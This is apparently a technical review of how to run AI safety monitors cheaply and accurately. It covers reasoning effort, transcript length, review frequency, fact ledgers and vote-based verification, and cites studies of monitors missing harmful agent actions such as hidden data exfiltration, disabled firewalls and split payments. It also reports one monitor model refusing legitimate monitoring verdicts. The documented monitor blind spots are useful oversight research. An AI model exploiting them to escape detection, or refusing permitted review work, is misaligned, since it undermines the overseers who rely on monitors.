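Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama classifier separates harmful from harmless messages about equally well at false positive rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, with the bell-curve measure d′ between 1.97 and 2.07. With reasoning, d′ falls from 1.76 at the default threshold, where 15.3% of harmless messages raise an alarm, to 1.24 at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over nine datasets, but the decline is much too large to come from rounding.

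### Recovering the lost recall

The simplest remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. If the model wrongly scores an item 0.99 with reasoning but 0.4 without it, the average is about 0.7. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, better than either method alone. It was much less useful on the safety task. Among five ordinary language models, averaging beat running without reasoning by at most 1.3 points for three and did worse for the other two. Averaging also takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, so it suits an operator who has enough compute for reasoning but needs a strict threshold.

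They also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a stated percentage certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real chat messages, adding this one-sentence instruction with a 90% threshold raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Reasoning still did worse than the quick verdict overall.

These results apply to scores taken from token probabilities, but many monitors write their score as a number. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence from 0 to 100, reasoning raised average recall at a 1% false positive rate from 10.0% to 15.5%. With token probabilities and the same prompts, reasoning lowered recall from 30.6%, the highest of the four results, to 16.8%. An operator who can only get written scores therefore has less reason to expect an improvement from switching reasoning off.

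### When the judge already has the answer

*SLMJURY*, Laddha and colleagues' study of small models as judges, often suits the question of length better because it compares a 10-token limit with an 8,192-token limit on the same material. Its 16 judges, which had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, marked whether two other models' solutions to problems from eight test sets were correct. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per setting. Thirteen of the judges worked under both limits, and the other three, which always reason, were left out.

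On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with short verdicts, gaining 2 to 7 points on individual test sets. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the longer limit. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there rose from 71% to 95% with reasoning.

On average across the eight test sets, reasoning helped weak judges and slightly hurt several strong ones. It raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 43.2% to 65.5%, but lowered the accuracy of Phi-4, the most accurate judge in the study, from 89.6% to 87.2%.

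The judges had the correct answer in front of them, so this result does not show that a monitor can judge mathematics, or anything like it, in one word. A monitor has no answer key that lists which actions were harmful. With the answer supplied, marking a solution requires little more than comparing two numbers, and the prompt for short verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer. The study also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, so a judge that reasoned at length and marked such a solution wrong because of a faulty step would have lost a point.

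*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight monitors found errors in 237 physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions left unflagged, from 0.64 to 0.80. All the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 30 points. In the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, recall did not improve and may have fallen.

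The researchers then gave seven of the monitors a false answer key that matched a solution's own wrong answer. The share of these faulty solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key, and well below the share with no key. So the monitors were mostly checking the conclusion rather than the argument. An agent that reaches an acceptable result by forbidden means would pass this kind of check.

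The result for mathematics reverses when the judge has no answer key. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen3 family, which also appears in *SLMJURY*, choose the better of two responses with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse, which fits the safety results of Chegini and colleagues.

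Zhang and colleagues read through individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when the better response was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Irrelevant material similarly diluted the judgements of auditors with time to spare in Glover's experiment.

The answer key doesn't explain every result in *SLMJURY*, because Qwen3-4B gained 23 points from reasoning on WinoGrande, where the judges also had the key. Laddha and colleagues suggest that common-sense inference is harder to settle in ten tokens, but it's not obvious why a judge with the answer would need much inference. They tested only limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens, so we can't tell from the study whether 100 would have been enough.

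The study also found that reasoning can change how sensitive a monitor is to instructions about strictness. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points when it answered in one word and by 11.9 points when it reasoned, whereas an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more sensitive to such instructions without reasoning. Operators who adjust a monitor's threshold through its prompt should therefore retest the wording when they change the reasoning length.

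### How the benefit changes with length

Studies that vary the length in smaller steps mostly measure how well models *solve* problems, not how well they monitor. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two reasoning models to think for anywhere from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it going. On 60 AIME problems, the better model's accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off:

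| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Harder problems needed more reasoning. On a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and around 8,000 on the hardest. A single cap would therefore be too high for the easy problems or too low for the hard ones.

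The decline at the end is less certain than the study's title suggests. A fall of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues support it by counting the answers that changed as the reasoning grew. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 18 correct answers out of 60, but their own accuracy figures show a rise of about one point over the same range, so the count and the accuracy figures can't both be right. On 198 science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. This is stronger evidence, but the difference is still only about five questions.

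Sun and colleagues found similar reversals when they varied effort settings. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, solved five of 89 terminal tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a follow-up with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The evidence for a plateau is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a decline. Operators can expect the last few thousand tokens to improve accuracy very little, but can't count on a gain from removing them.

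A monitor's curve may also flatten at a different point than a solver's, because a monitor reads an existing record instead of constructing an answer, and most of the records are harmless and probably easy to clear. The token counts above are therefore no guide to where a monitor's cap should be. A solver also has no false positive rate, so the accuracy curves cannot show the kind of damage that Chegini and colleagues found.

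Switching reasoning off can make a monitor that investigates with tools, like the agent in the middle of OpenAI's system, more expensive to run. Sun and colleagues found this effect in solvers. On tasks that every setting solved, the small GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the growing history again, so the tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. A monitor that gives its verdict in a single call does not have this problem.

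### Large current models as judges

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reasoning length in a large, current monitor. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, collected records of agents carrying out 305 long tasks on a computer and had people label every step. A judge then read each whole record at once, including as many as hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. These questions concern competence rather than harm, but they require the same kind of reading as monitoring.

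The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's macro-F1 scores at each effort level. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false positives and averages the result over "yes" and "no" verdicts. People scored 97.6 on completion and 91.6 on feasibility.

| Effort | Tokens written per record | Score on completion | Score on feasibility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 67.8 | 67.5 | $189 |
| Low | 2,706 | 86.8 | 65.9 | $193 |
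| Medium | 3,631 | 91.3 | 64.1 | $199 |
| High | 4,900 | 93.3 | 65.8 | $206 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 93.8 | 65.3 | $220 |
| Max | 12,004 | 94.3 | 61.9 | $250 |

Scores on completion rise steeply with more reasoning and then level off, as in the solving studies. Cutting from max to medium effort saves 20% of the bill and loses 3 points. Cutting from medium to none saves only 5% of the medium-effort bill and loses 23.5 points. The second cut is a poor trade because each record takes about 145,000 tokens to read, so reasoning is a small part of the cost.

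The smaller models' scores followed reasoning effort less consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 82.8 on completion with no reasoning, 80.0 at low effort and 94.8 at max. Wang and colleagues suggest that a low setting may cut written reasoning short, a problem that doesn't arise when the model isn't reasoning in writing. Operators therefore can't assume that a model will do at least as well at low effort as with no reasoning.

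Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on feasibility judgments. People judged 15.3% of the steps to have an infeasible subgoal. Sol reported 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at max effort, so longer reasoning made it less likely to report a real problem. The study has only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from a change in Sol's threshold for reporting a problem. A monitor with the same tendency would flag less when it reasoned longer, and its recall would fall if the operator didn't adjust the threshold.

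Other recent studies of judges mostly find small effects from changing the effort level, with large differences between models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) covers nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When classifying answers as accurate or not, the judges were right 96.5% of the time at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. Low effort did no worse even on a difficult subset where they were right only about 64% of the time.

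*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts on proofs with a reference grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the grade 84% of the time with either about 2,400 or about 10,400 tokens of reasoning, although the longer setting cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 72% agreement at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at extra-high effort.

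Reasoning has just as uneven an effect on judges that use tools. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini generally judged agents' work better at medium effort than at low, but high effort brought no consistent further improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning than without it.

These results for larger models are reported as accuracy, agreement or F1, none of which measures recall at a 1% false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found overconfidence in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it remains unclear whether the largest current models are also overconfident.

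### When shortening is safe

Shortening a monitor's reasoning is reasonably safe when the evidence for the verdict is plainly visible in the input, but risky when the monitor has to connect several facts to reach it. When judging a single message, the safety classifiers of Chegini and colleagues lost little or no accuracy without reasoning, and in most cases gained recall at strict thresholds. *SLMJURY* reports similar results in mathematics for judges that only have to compare two answers. But switching reasoning off reduced accuracy by a moderate to very large amount on FinanceBench, mathematics without an answer key, and the completion judgements in *OSWorld-Pro*.

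For example, a monitor can probably recognise without much reasoning that a command deletes a user's entire home directory. It is more likely to need reasoning to notice that a file the agent is uploading is a renamed copy of a password list the agent opened forty steps earlier. But reasoning can also help where it seems unnecessary, as it did on WinoGrande, where the answer was in the text of the question.

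How far an operator should cut reasoning depends on how much of the monitor's cost comes from it. When the monitor reads long transcripts, the operator can usually lower a high effort setting to medium at little risk, because the gains have mostly levelled off by medium. Going from medium to none would save very little money and might reduce recall a lot. When the monitor reviews short commands one at a time, reasoning makes up most of the cost, so it is worth properly testing verdicts without reasoning, with scores from token probabilities if the provider supplies them. If only some actions turn out to need reasoning, the operator can also keep it for a second check on those.

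GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded so differently to the same kind of change that a result for one model is weak evidence about another. The operator has to repeat the trial whenever the monitor's model changes, even if the effort setting keeps the same name.

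## Reading less of the record, or reading it more often

Reading takes most of the compute used to monitor a long session, so the operator's main choice is how much of the record the monitor reads and how often. The monitor can read the whole transcript once, after the agent has finished. It can also read the record so far after every action, or after every tenth. Or it can review every action but see only a recent window, such as the last 20,000 tokens, or a summary of the older material.

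The most thorough of these options uses 250 times as many tokens as reading the record once at the end. The extra reading does not always improve accuracy, because monitors miss more when they read more at once.

### What rereading costs

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, including its result. One reading at the end takes 0.5 million tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each action reads 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second time and 500,000 the last time, which adds up to about 125 million. For n actions of a tokens each, with a review after every k actions, the total is

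a × n × (n/k + 1) / 2

Rereading the whole record after every tenth action therefore takes 12.75 million tokens, while reading a 20,000-token window at every action takes about 10 million. If the session were twice as long, the window would take about twice as many tokens, but rereading everything would take about four times as many.

The table gives the cost of reading this one session at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier.

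| What the monitor reads | Reviews | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, once at the end | 1 | 0.5 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Record so far, after every tenth action | 50 | 12.75 million | $25.50 | $2.48 |
| Record so far, after every action | 500 | 125 million | $250.50 | $13.73 |
| Last 20,000 tokens, after every action | 500 | 10 million | $19.60 | $19.60 |

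With caching, the sliding window becomes the most expensive option. A growing record gets the discount on everything except the newest actions, but a sliding window gets none, because the beginning of the prompt changes each time the oldest action drops out.

The operator can get the discount back by letting the window grow from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens, then dropping the oldest 20,000 at once and repeating. The monitor reads about 15 million tokens instead of 10 million, but the cost falls to about $3.80.

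All the cached prices apply only if no more than five minutes pass between reviews. With a review after every tenth action, the agent has to average less than 30 seconds per action. If the stored copy expired before every review, the operator would pay the storage surcharge without saving anything, and the bill would be about $32. Writing the verdicts, at 500 tokens each, adds $2.50 for 500 reviews and 25 cents for 50.

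### How much monitors miss in long transcripts

The most direct measurements come from Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* (2026). Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier test sets for monitors rarely included transcripts over 100,000. Martin and Roger therefore built longer transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classify them.

For the easier test, the researchers took a harmless transcript from Claude Code and added one plainly harmful command, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. For the harder test, they took transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall and joined them to harmless Claude Code transcripts. The monitor's prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact, and the monitor had to answer "true" or "false". The researchers adjusted the prompt's wording for each model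 until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

On the harder test, the three models missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than with the original transcript alone. The practical effect depends on the initial miss rate. For example, a monitor that misses 2% of harmful actions in short transcripts would miss 4% if that rate doubled and 60% if it rose thirtyfold.

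The monitors answered only "true" or "false", so we can't tell how much worse they became at recognising harm and how much less likely they became to report harm they recognised. Martin and Roger did not measure the false positive rate precisely, and they warn that comparing one model across lengths is safer than comparing the models with each other. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the effect may have changed.

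The position of the harmful action mattered as well as the length of the transcript. Monitors did worst when the action was in the middle, especially when they did not reason first. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without reasoning caught 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also got worse, but by much less.

An earlier study, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), found no notable effect of position when models had to find one sentence that answered a question. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that all of them became less reliable as the input grew. In the sentence-finding task, performance fell faster with length when the sentence had less in common with the wording of the question. A monitor's question, roughly "did the agent do anything harmful?", has very little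 in common with the text of a shell command, which may be why monitors struggle more than models that are told what to look for.

More reasoning usually raised recall in Martin and Roger's tests, which is another reason to leave reasoning on for long transcripts. The exceptions were Opus 4.6, which did not use a larger reasoning budget when given one, and GPT-5.4, which gained nothing from extra reasoning when all the added material came before the firewall transcript.

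Extra training did not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts that contained planted one-line commands. The model improved a lot on the test that closely resembled its training data, but its gain on the firewall transcripts was too small to distinguish from chance. Training on artificial business logs helped slightly with the planted commands and made the firewall results worse.

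### Length or clutter

Longer transcripts also contain more material that resembles the evidence, which could explain some of the loss. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tried to separate this effect from the effect of length. It gave models a list of keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. It varied the input from 512 to 32,000 tokens and filled the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. At equal length, the loss depended on the filler. A single statement that gave the same key a different value made the loss 9 to 110 times as large.

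By analogy, a monitor might handle 20,000 tokens of installation messages quite well but make mistakes when a user allows the agent to delete one folder and later names a different one, because either could be mistaken for the folder the user permitted. If so, the number of tokens removed is a poor guide to how much a cut will help. But the study tested looking up a value, and its longest input was a small fraction of the 800,000 tokens in the monitoring tests, so it doesn't show that length is harmless at that scale.

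Average accuracy can also hide the loss. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that extra context improves a model's answers to some questions and worsens its answers to others, and that the affected questions differ between models. Two versions of a monitor with the same overall accuracy may therefore miss different harmful actions, so an operator who shortens the record should compare the verdicts case by case.

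### More frequent reviews

A monitor that reads the record after every tenth action sees each harmful action at least once while it is still near the end of the record. Martin and Roger had monitors read the record up to a series of cut-off points, and the monitors caught more when they read more often. This fits their result on position, since an action in the middle of the finished record was near the end in an earlier reading.

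In the example session, reviewing after every tenth action costs $2.73 with caching, including the verdicts, compared with about $1 for a single reading at the end. It also gives the operator a chance to stop the agent partway through, although up to nine more actions may run before the next review. (Reviewing a random share of the actions saves money differently, and a later section covers it.)

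Each extra review can raise another false alarm. If each of 50 reviews had an independent 2% chance of flagging a harmless session, 64% of harmless sessions would raise at least one alarm. The true figure should be lower, because consecutive reviews cover almost the same text and their errors will tend to coincide. But the false-alarm rate for the whole session can't be lower than the highest rate for any single review.

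More frequent review also doesn't always catch more errors. Yeadon and colleagues, whose work on answer keys appeared earlier, showed eight monitors physics solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and counted a solution as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. The monitors missed 42% of the faulty solutions this way, compared with 38% when they read the whole solution once. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614.

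These averages imply a false positive rate of about 35% either way, so going step by step did not increase false alarms for the typical monitor. But the rate varied widely between monitors. When going step by step, Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3% of sound solutions, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged about 82%. The monitors may have missed more errors this way because they could not see the later steps, and a wrong conclusion often reveals an earlier mistake. An agent's transcript has no such final answer, but later actions can still reveal the purpose of an earlier one. A monitor that reviews during the session should therefore also read the complete transcript once at the end.

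The operator also needs to set the threshold based on whole sessions, not single readings. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless sessions, they would take the highest score from each harmless test session and choose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. A threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate for a single reading would be too low for a session read 50 times.

Martin and Roger also tried inserting a reminder to look for harmful actions after each tool call in the transcript, which takes less compute. Reminders of 30 tokens would add only 3% to the length of the example session. The reminders helped monitors notice the plainly harmful commands, but not the subtler firewall cases with 300,000 tokens of harmless material on each side. A reminder can refocus a monitor on a command it would recognise in isolation, but apparently doesn't help much with one that takes more interpretation.

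### Extracting the facts before judging

Longer transcripts can also make harmless sessions look suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave seven Claude models the records of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays what she owes her friends. The models scored each record from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Each harmful record was paired with a harmless one that was identical except that it lacked the violation. The violation could be a payment to a slightly misspelled address, a payment to the wrong person, a large payment split into smaller ones, or money taken from a category the user had ruled out.

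The researchers measured the "suspicion gap", the average score of the harmful records minus the average score of the harmless ones. As the records grew past 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap shrank almost to zero. Monitors gave higher scores to some sets of harmless records longer than 30,000 tokens than to the harmful records. Changing the threshold can't fix that, because lowering it to catch the harmful records would flag at least as many harmless ones.

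Yang and colleagues then split the review into two stages. A model read the full transcript and wrote a short ledger of relevant facts, such as who was supposed to be paid and who was paid. A second call received only the ledger and gave the score. This kept Sonnet 4.5's gap above 1.5 points for most of the violations, even in the longest transcripts.

The ledger also reduced refusals. As a single-stage monitor assessing split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to give a verdict on any record under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it treated the prompt as a request for help with money laundering. It did not refuse to extract the payments as a neutral list, but the neutral wording sometimes led the second stage to miss the harmful pattern in the payments. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model tested, improved little on the more complex violations even with a ledger.

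There were only 20 records for each combination of length and position. If scores vary by about one point from record to record, a gap based on 20 pairs could be off by around 0.6 points either way. An error of that size is too small to account for a gap of 1.5 points, but it could change how the models rank or the length at which the problem appears to start.

The researchers also lengthened the records artificially, by inserting extra email and file searches. For the misspelled addresses and wrong recipients, these searches made up 10% or less of the records between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, but 47% of those between 30,000 and 40,000. A monitor may have treated the odd searches themselves as suspicious. That can't fully explain why the gap collapsed, because it also collapsed for split payments, where the inserted searches never made up more than about 10%.

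The comparison also gave the ledger an advantage unrelated to length. Its extraction prompt was tailored to each type of violation, whereas the ordinary monitor had a general prompt. The general prompt included an instruction that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. This could easily lead a monitor to clear an unauthorised payment, and may be why the ordinary monitor did poorly on two of the four violations at every length.

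Telling a monitor what to look for can make it much more accurate, even on short records. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine monitors on whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the most visible cases, where the leaked value had the wrong type for the field, telling the monitors to check the type raised balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Part of the ledger's benefit may therefore come from its more specific questions. An operator can test this by asking a single-stage monitor the same questions.

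*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test of organising the evidence. It introduces a program that groups each request in a coding session with the agent's actions and replies, sorts these groups by task and keeps a reference to the original text. The program makes no model calls, so it adds almost no compute. In each of 100 real sessions, eight models had to find the decision that the user might want to check, and their answers were scored against the user's later complaint. Compared with the raw record, the organised version raised the scores of seven models by 1 to 10 points and lowered the eighth model's score by half a point. These decisions were debatable rather than harmful, but the result suggests that organising the record can help a monitor even when nobody tells it which violation to expect.

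The references matter because a model that receives an account of events may stop checking it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared a judge that read the record of an agent's actions with one that inspected the resulting state of the system, such as its files. The two judges missed different harms. A single judge with access to both sources did not combine their strengths, because it tended not to inspect the system once it had the record. In a two-stage monitor, the second stage can check the ledger only if each entry points to lines of the record that it can open.

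Writing a ledger at the end saves no reading, since a model still has to read all 0.5 million tokens. Running the four tailored extractions on the same transcript would cost about $1.40 with caching. A running ledger does reduce the reading. If the monitor reads a 2,000-token ledger and the ten newest actions at each review, it reads 0.6 million tokens over the session, for $1.20. Rewriting the ledger 50 times adds $1 and the verdicts add 25 cents, for a total of $2.45, which is only slightly less than the $2.73 for rereading everything at the same points. Because the saving is so small, the main reason to use a ledger is accuracy. But Yang and colleagues tested only ledgers written from the complete record, and by action 300 a running ledger may have dropped a fact that seemed unimportant at action 30.

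### When a shorter record is enough

A window of recent actions is enough when a few neighbouring actions reveal the harm. If an agent deletes the user's home directory, the command is in the window, and the monitor doesn't have to find it among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. In such cases, reading less of the record can save money and raise recall, at least compared with rereading all of it without caching.

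A 20,000-token window is too short to catch the upload of the renamed password list from the previous section, however. The agent opened the list forty actions before uploading it, and at 1,000 tokens per action, the window covers only the last twenty. The monitor sees an ordinary-looking upload, and more reasoning can't reveal that the file contains passwords. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains monitors to step in before harm becomes irreversible, likewise notes that risk can accumulate over several steps, so the monitor has to look back.

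A plain window also soon drops the user's original request, along with any limits the user set in it. The operator should keep the request and any later changes to it at the top of every prompt. Choosing the rest of the material by type probably works better than choosing it by age. For example, Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier did better without the agent's own text and tool results.

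Results from working agents are another reason to be cautious about windows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how agents' success declined as tasks grew from 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling in length cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agents kept their normal context, and by about 50% when the researchers limited it. The loss could be smaller for monitors, because an agent needs old information to act and a monitor may need it only occasionally. But the agents also did worse when the researchers padded their context, so the fact that clutter hurts performance is not evidence that a crude cut will help.

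A monitor may catch harm that builds up gradually better by tracking suspicious connections than by reading either a window or the full record. Xu cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) of attacks spread across a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that saw more of the history. Adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

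Many sessions are short enough that the operator doesn't need to trim them for the monitor. *Releasing Benign Trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026) tested six monitors on 550 harmful and 550 harmless coding sessions that averaged about 30,000 characters, or perhaps 8,000 tokens. Reading one in full would cost less than 2 cents at Sonnet 5.5's price. Kimi K3, the most accurate monitor, caught 85.8% of the harmful sessions and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones.

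For a session of 500 actions, I expect a monitor to get the most accuracy for its compute by reading the record so far after every tenth action, with reasoning on, and checking the whole transcript once more through a ledger at the end.

At the prices above, that costs roughly $4. If the monitor has to block actions before they run, a window that moves in jumps can cover the actions in between for about $6 more, including the cost of the verdicts.

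None of these choices helps when the harm is spread over several sessions that each look harmless, even to a monitor that reads the whole session. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) caught some of these cases by grouping related sessions from different accounts and having a model read the suspicious groups together. This added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

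## Fewer repeated checks and cheaper verifiers

Without changing what the monitor reads, an operator can save money by checking each action fewer times or using a cheaper model. Most evidence on these two cuts comes from verifiers, models that judge whether an answer is correct, working on mathematics and code. They usually pick the best of several attempts at a problem whose answer the researchers know. A monitor judges a single action without an answer key, so only some of these results apply to it.

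### Written checks and single scores

A written verifier works through a solution in text and then gives a verdict. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run may follow a different argument and reach a different verdict. The operator can therefore run the check many times and combine the results. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) takes the probability of "Yes, this is correct" at the end of each check and averages it over as many as 32 checks.

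A scoring verifier reads a solution and outputs a single number without writing out any reasoning. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then trained the model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Running it again on the same input gives the same number, so repeated checks add no information. The same is mostly true of a monitor that answers in one word and has its score taken from token probabilities. An operator can therefore save money by cutting repeats only if the monitor writes out its reasoning.

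### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a written check is right 80% of the time and each run errs independently. The majority of three runs is then right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five runs, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose that every run gets the same 10% of cases wrong. For 80% accuracy overall, a single run must be right on 88.9% of the remaining cases. A majority vote of three runs raises that to 96.6%, but those cases make up only 90% of the total, so overall accuracy is 86.9%.

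| Votes | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Accuracy if 10% of cases fool every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

Reducing the number of votes from five to three lowers accuracy by 4.6 points in the middle column and by about 2 in the last. Operators lose less accuracy by cutting votes when the votes share more mistakes.

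### How many mistakes the votes share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

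effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel with the same correlation could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

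A third of the sentence pairs were the ones people disagreed about most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli also picked the best member in hindsight, using the same answers that scored the panel. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *SLMJURY* also found that juries of small models added almost nothing.

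Repeated runs of one model have a related problem, because they average out random variation but don't correct errors the model makes consistently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that a vote among the runs settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more runs only make the wrong result more certain.

How much random error a majority vote can remove depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared a single verdict with a majority of nine, drawing each verdict from one of eight AI judges at random. On competition mathematics, the vote raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of problems solved barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level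 science questions, the same vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the share of problems solved by 1.2 to 4.8 points, with larger gains when there were more candidate answers to choose from.

In a monitor's terms, the vote in mathematics lowered recall from 49.3% to 46.6% and the false positive rate from 6.9% to 4.5%. The bell-curve measure d′ rose slightly, from 1.47 to 1.61. The vote made the judges a little better at telling right from wrong but also more lenient, so an operator who tracked only recall would think it had done harm.

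*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements closest to monitoring. Its verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read records of agents working on tasks in a computer terminal. A single check scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task 74.7% of the time, and averaging 16 checks raised this to 77.4%. If the scores follow bell curves, averaging the 16 checks was about as accurate as averaging 1.3 independent ones. That estimate is rough because the sample was only 200 records.

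Kwok and colleagues gained more accuracy, without further runs, by averaging the 20 most likely scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. When they split the question into three criteria, the combined score was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion. An operator who runs repeated checks should therefore first try using the score probabilities, then asking a different question on each run.

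### How much compute verification needs before it pays off

Most studies of repeated checks count the number of solutions a verifier needs and ignore what the checks cost. Singhi and colleagues counted both. They compared written verification with simply taking the most common answer among many solutions, which needs no verifier at all. Their cost formula is

C = S × (1 + λ × V)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The checks were up to twice as long as the solutions, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

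Verification looked very efficient when measured by the number of solutions, since it matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many. At equal compute, however, the vote did better. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on high-school competition problems, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match the vote's accuracy and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Other models and subjects followed the same pattern. With QwQ-32B, verification needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much for a 2.5% gain. Verification helped most on hard problems. It almost doubled the success rate on the 2024 AIME contest, but only with 256 times as much compute.

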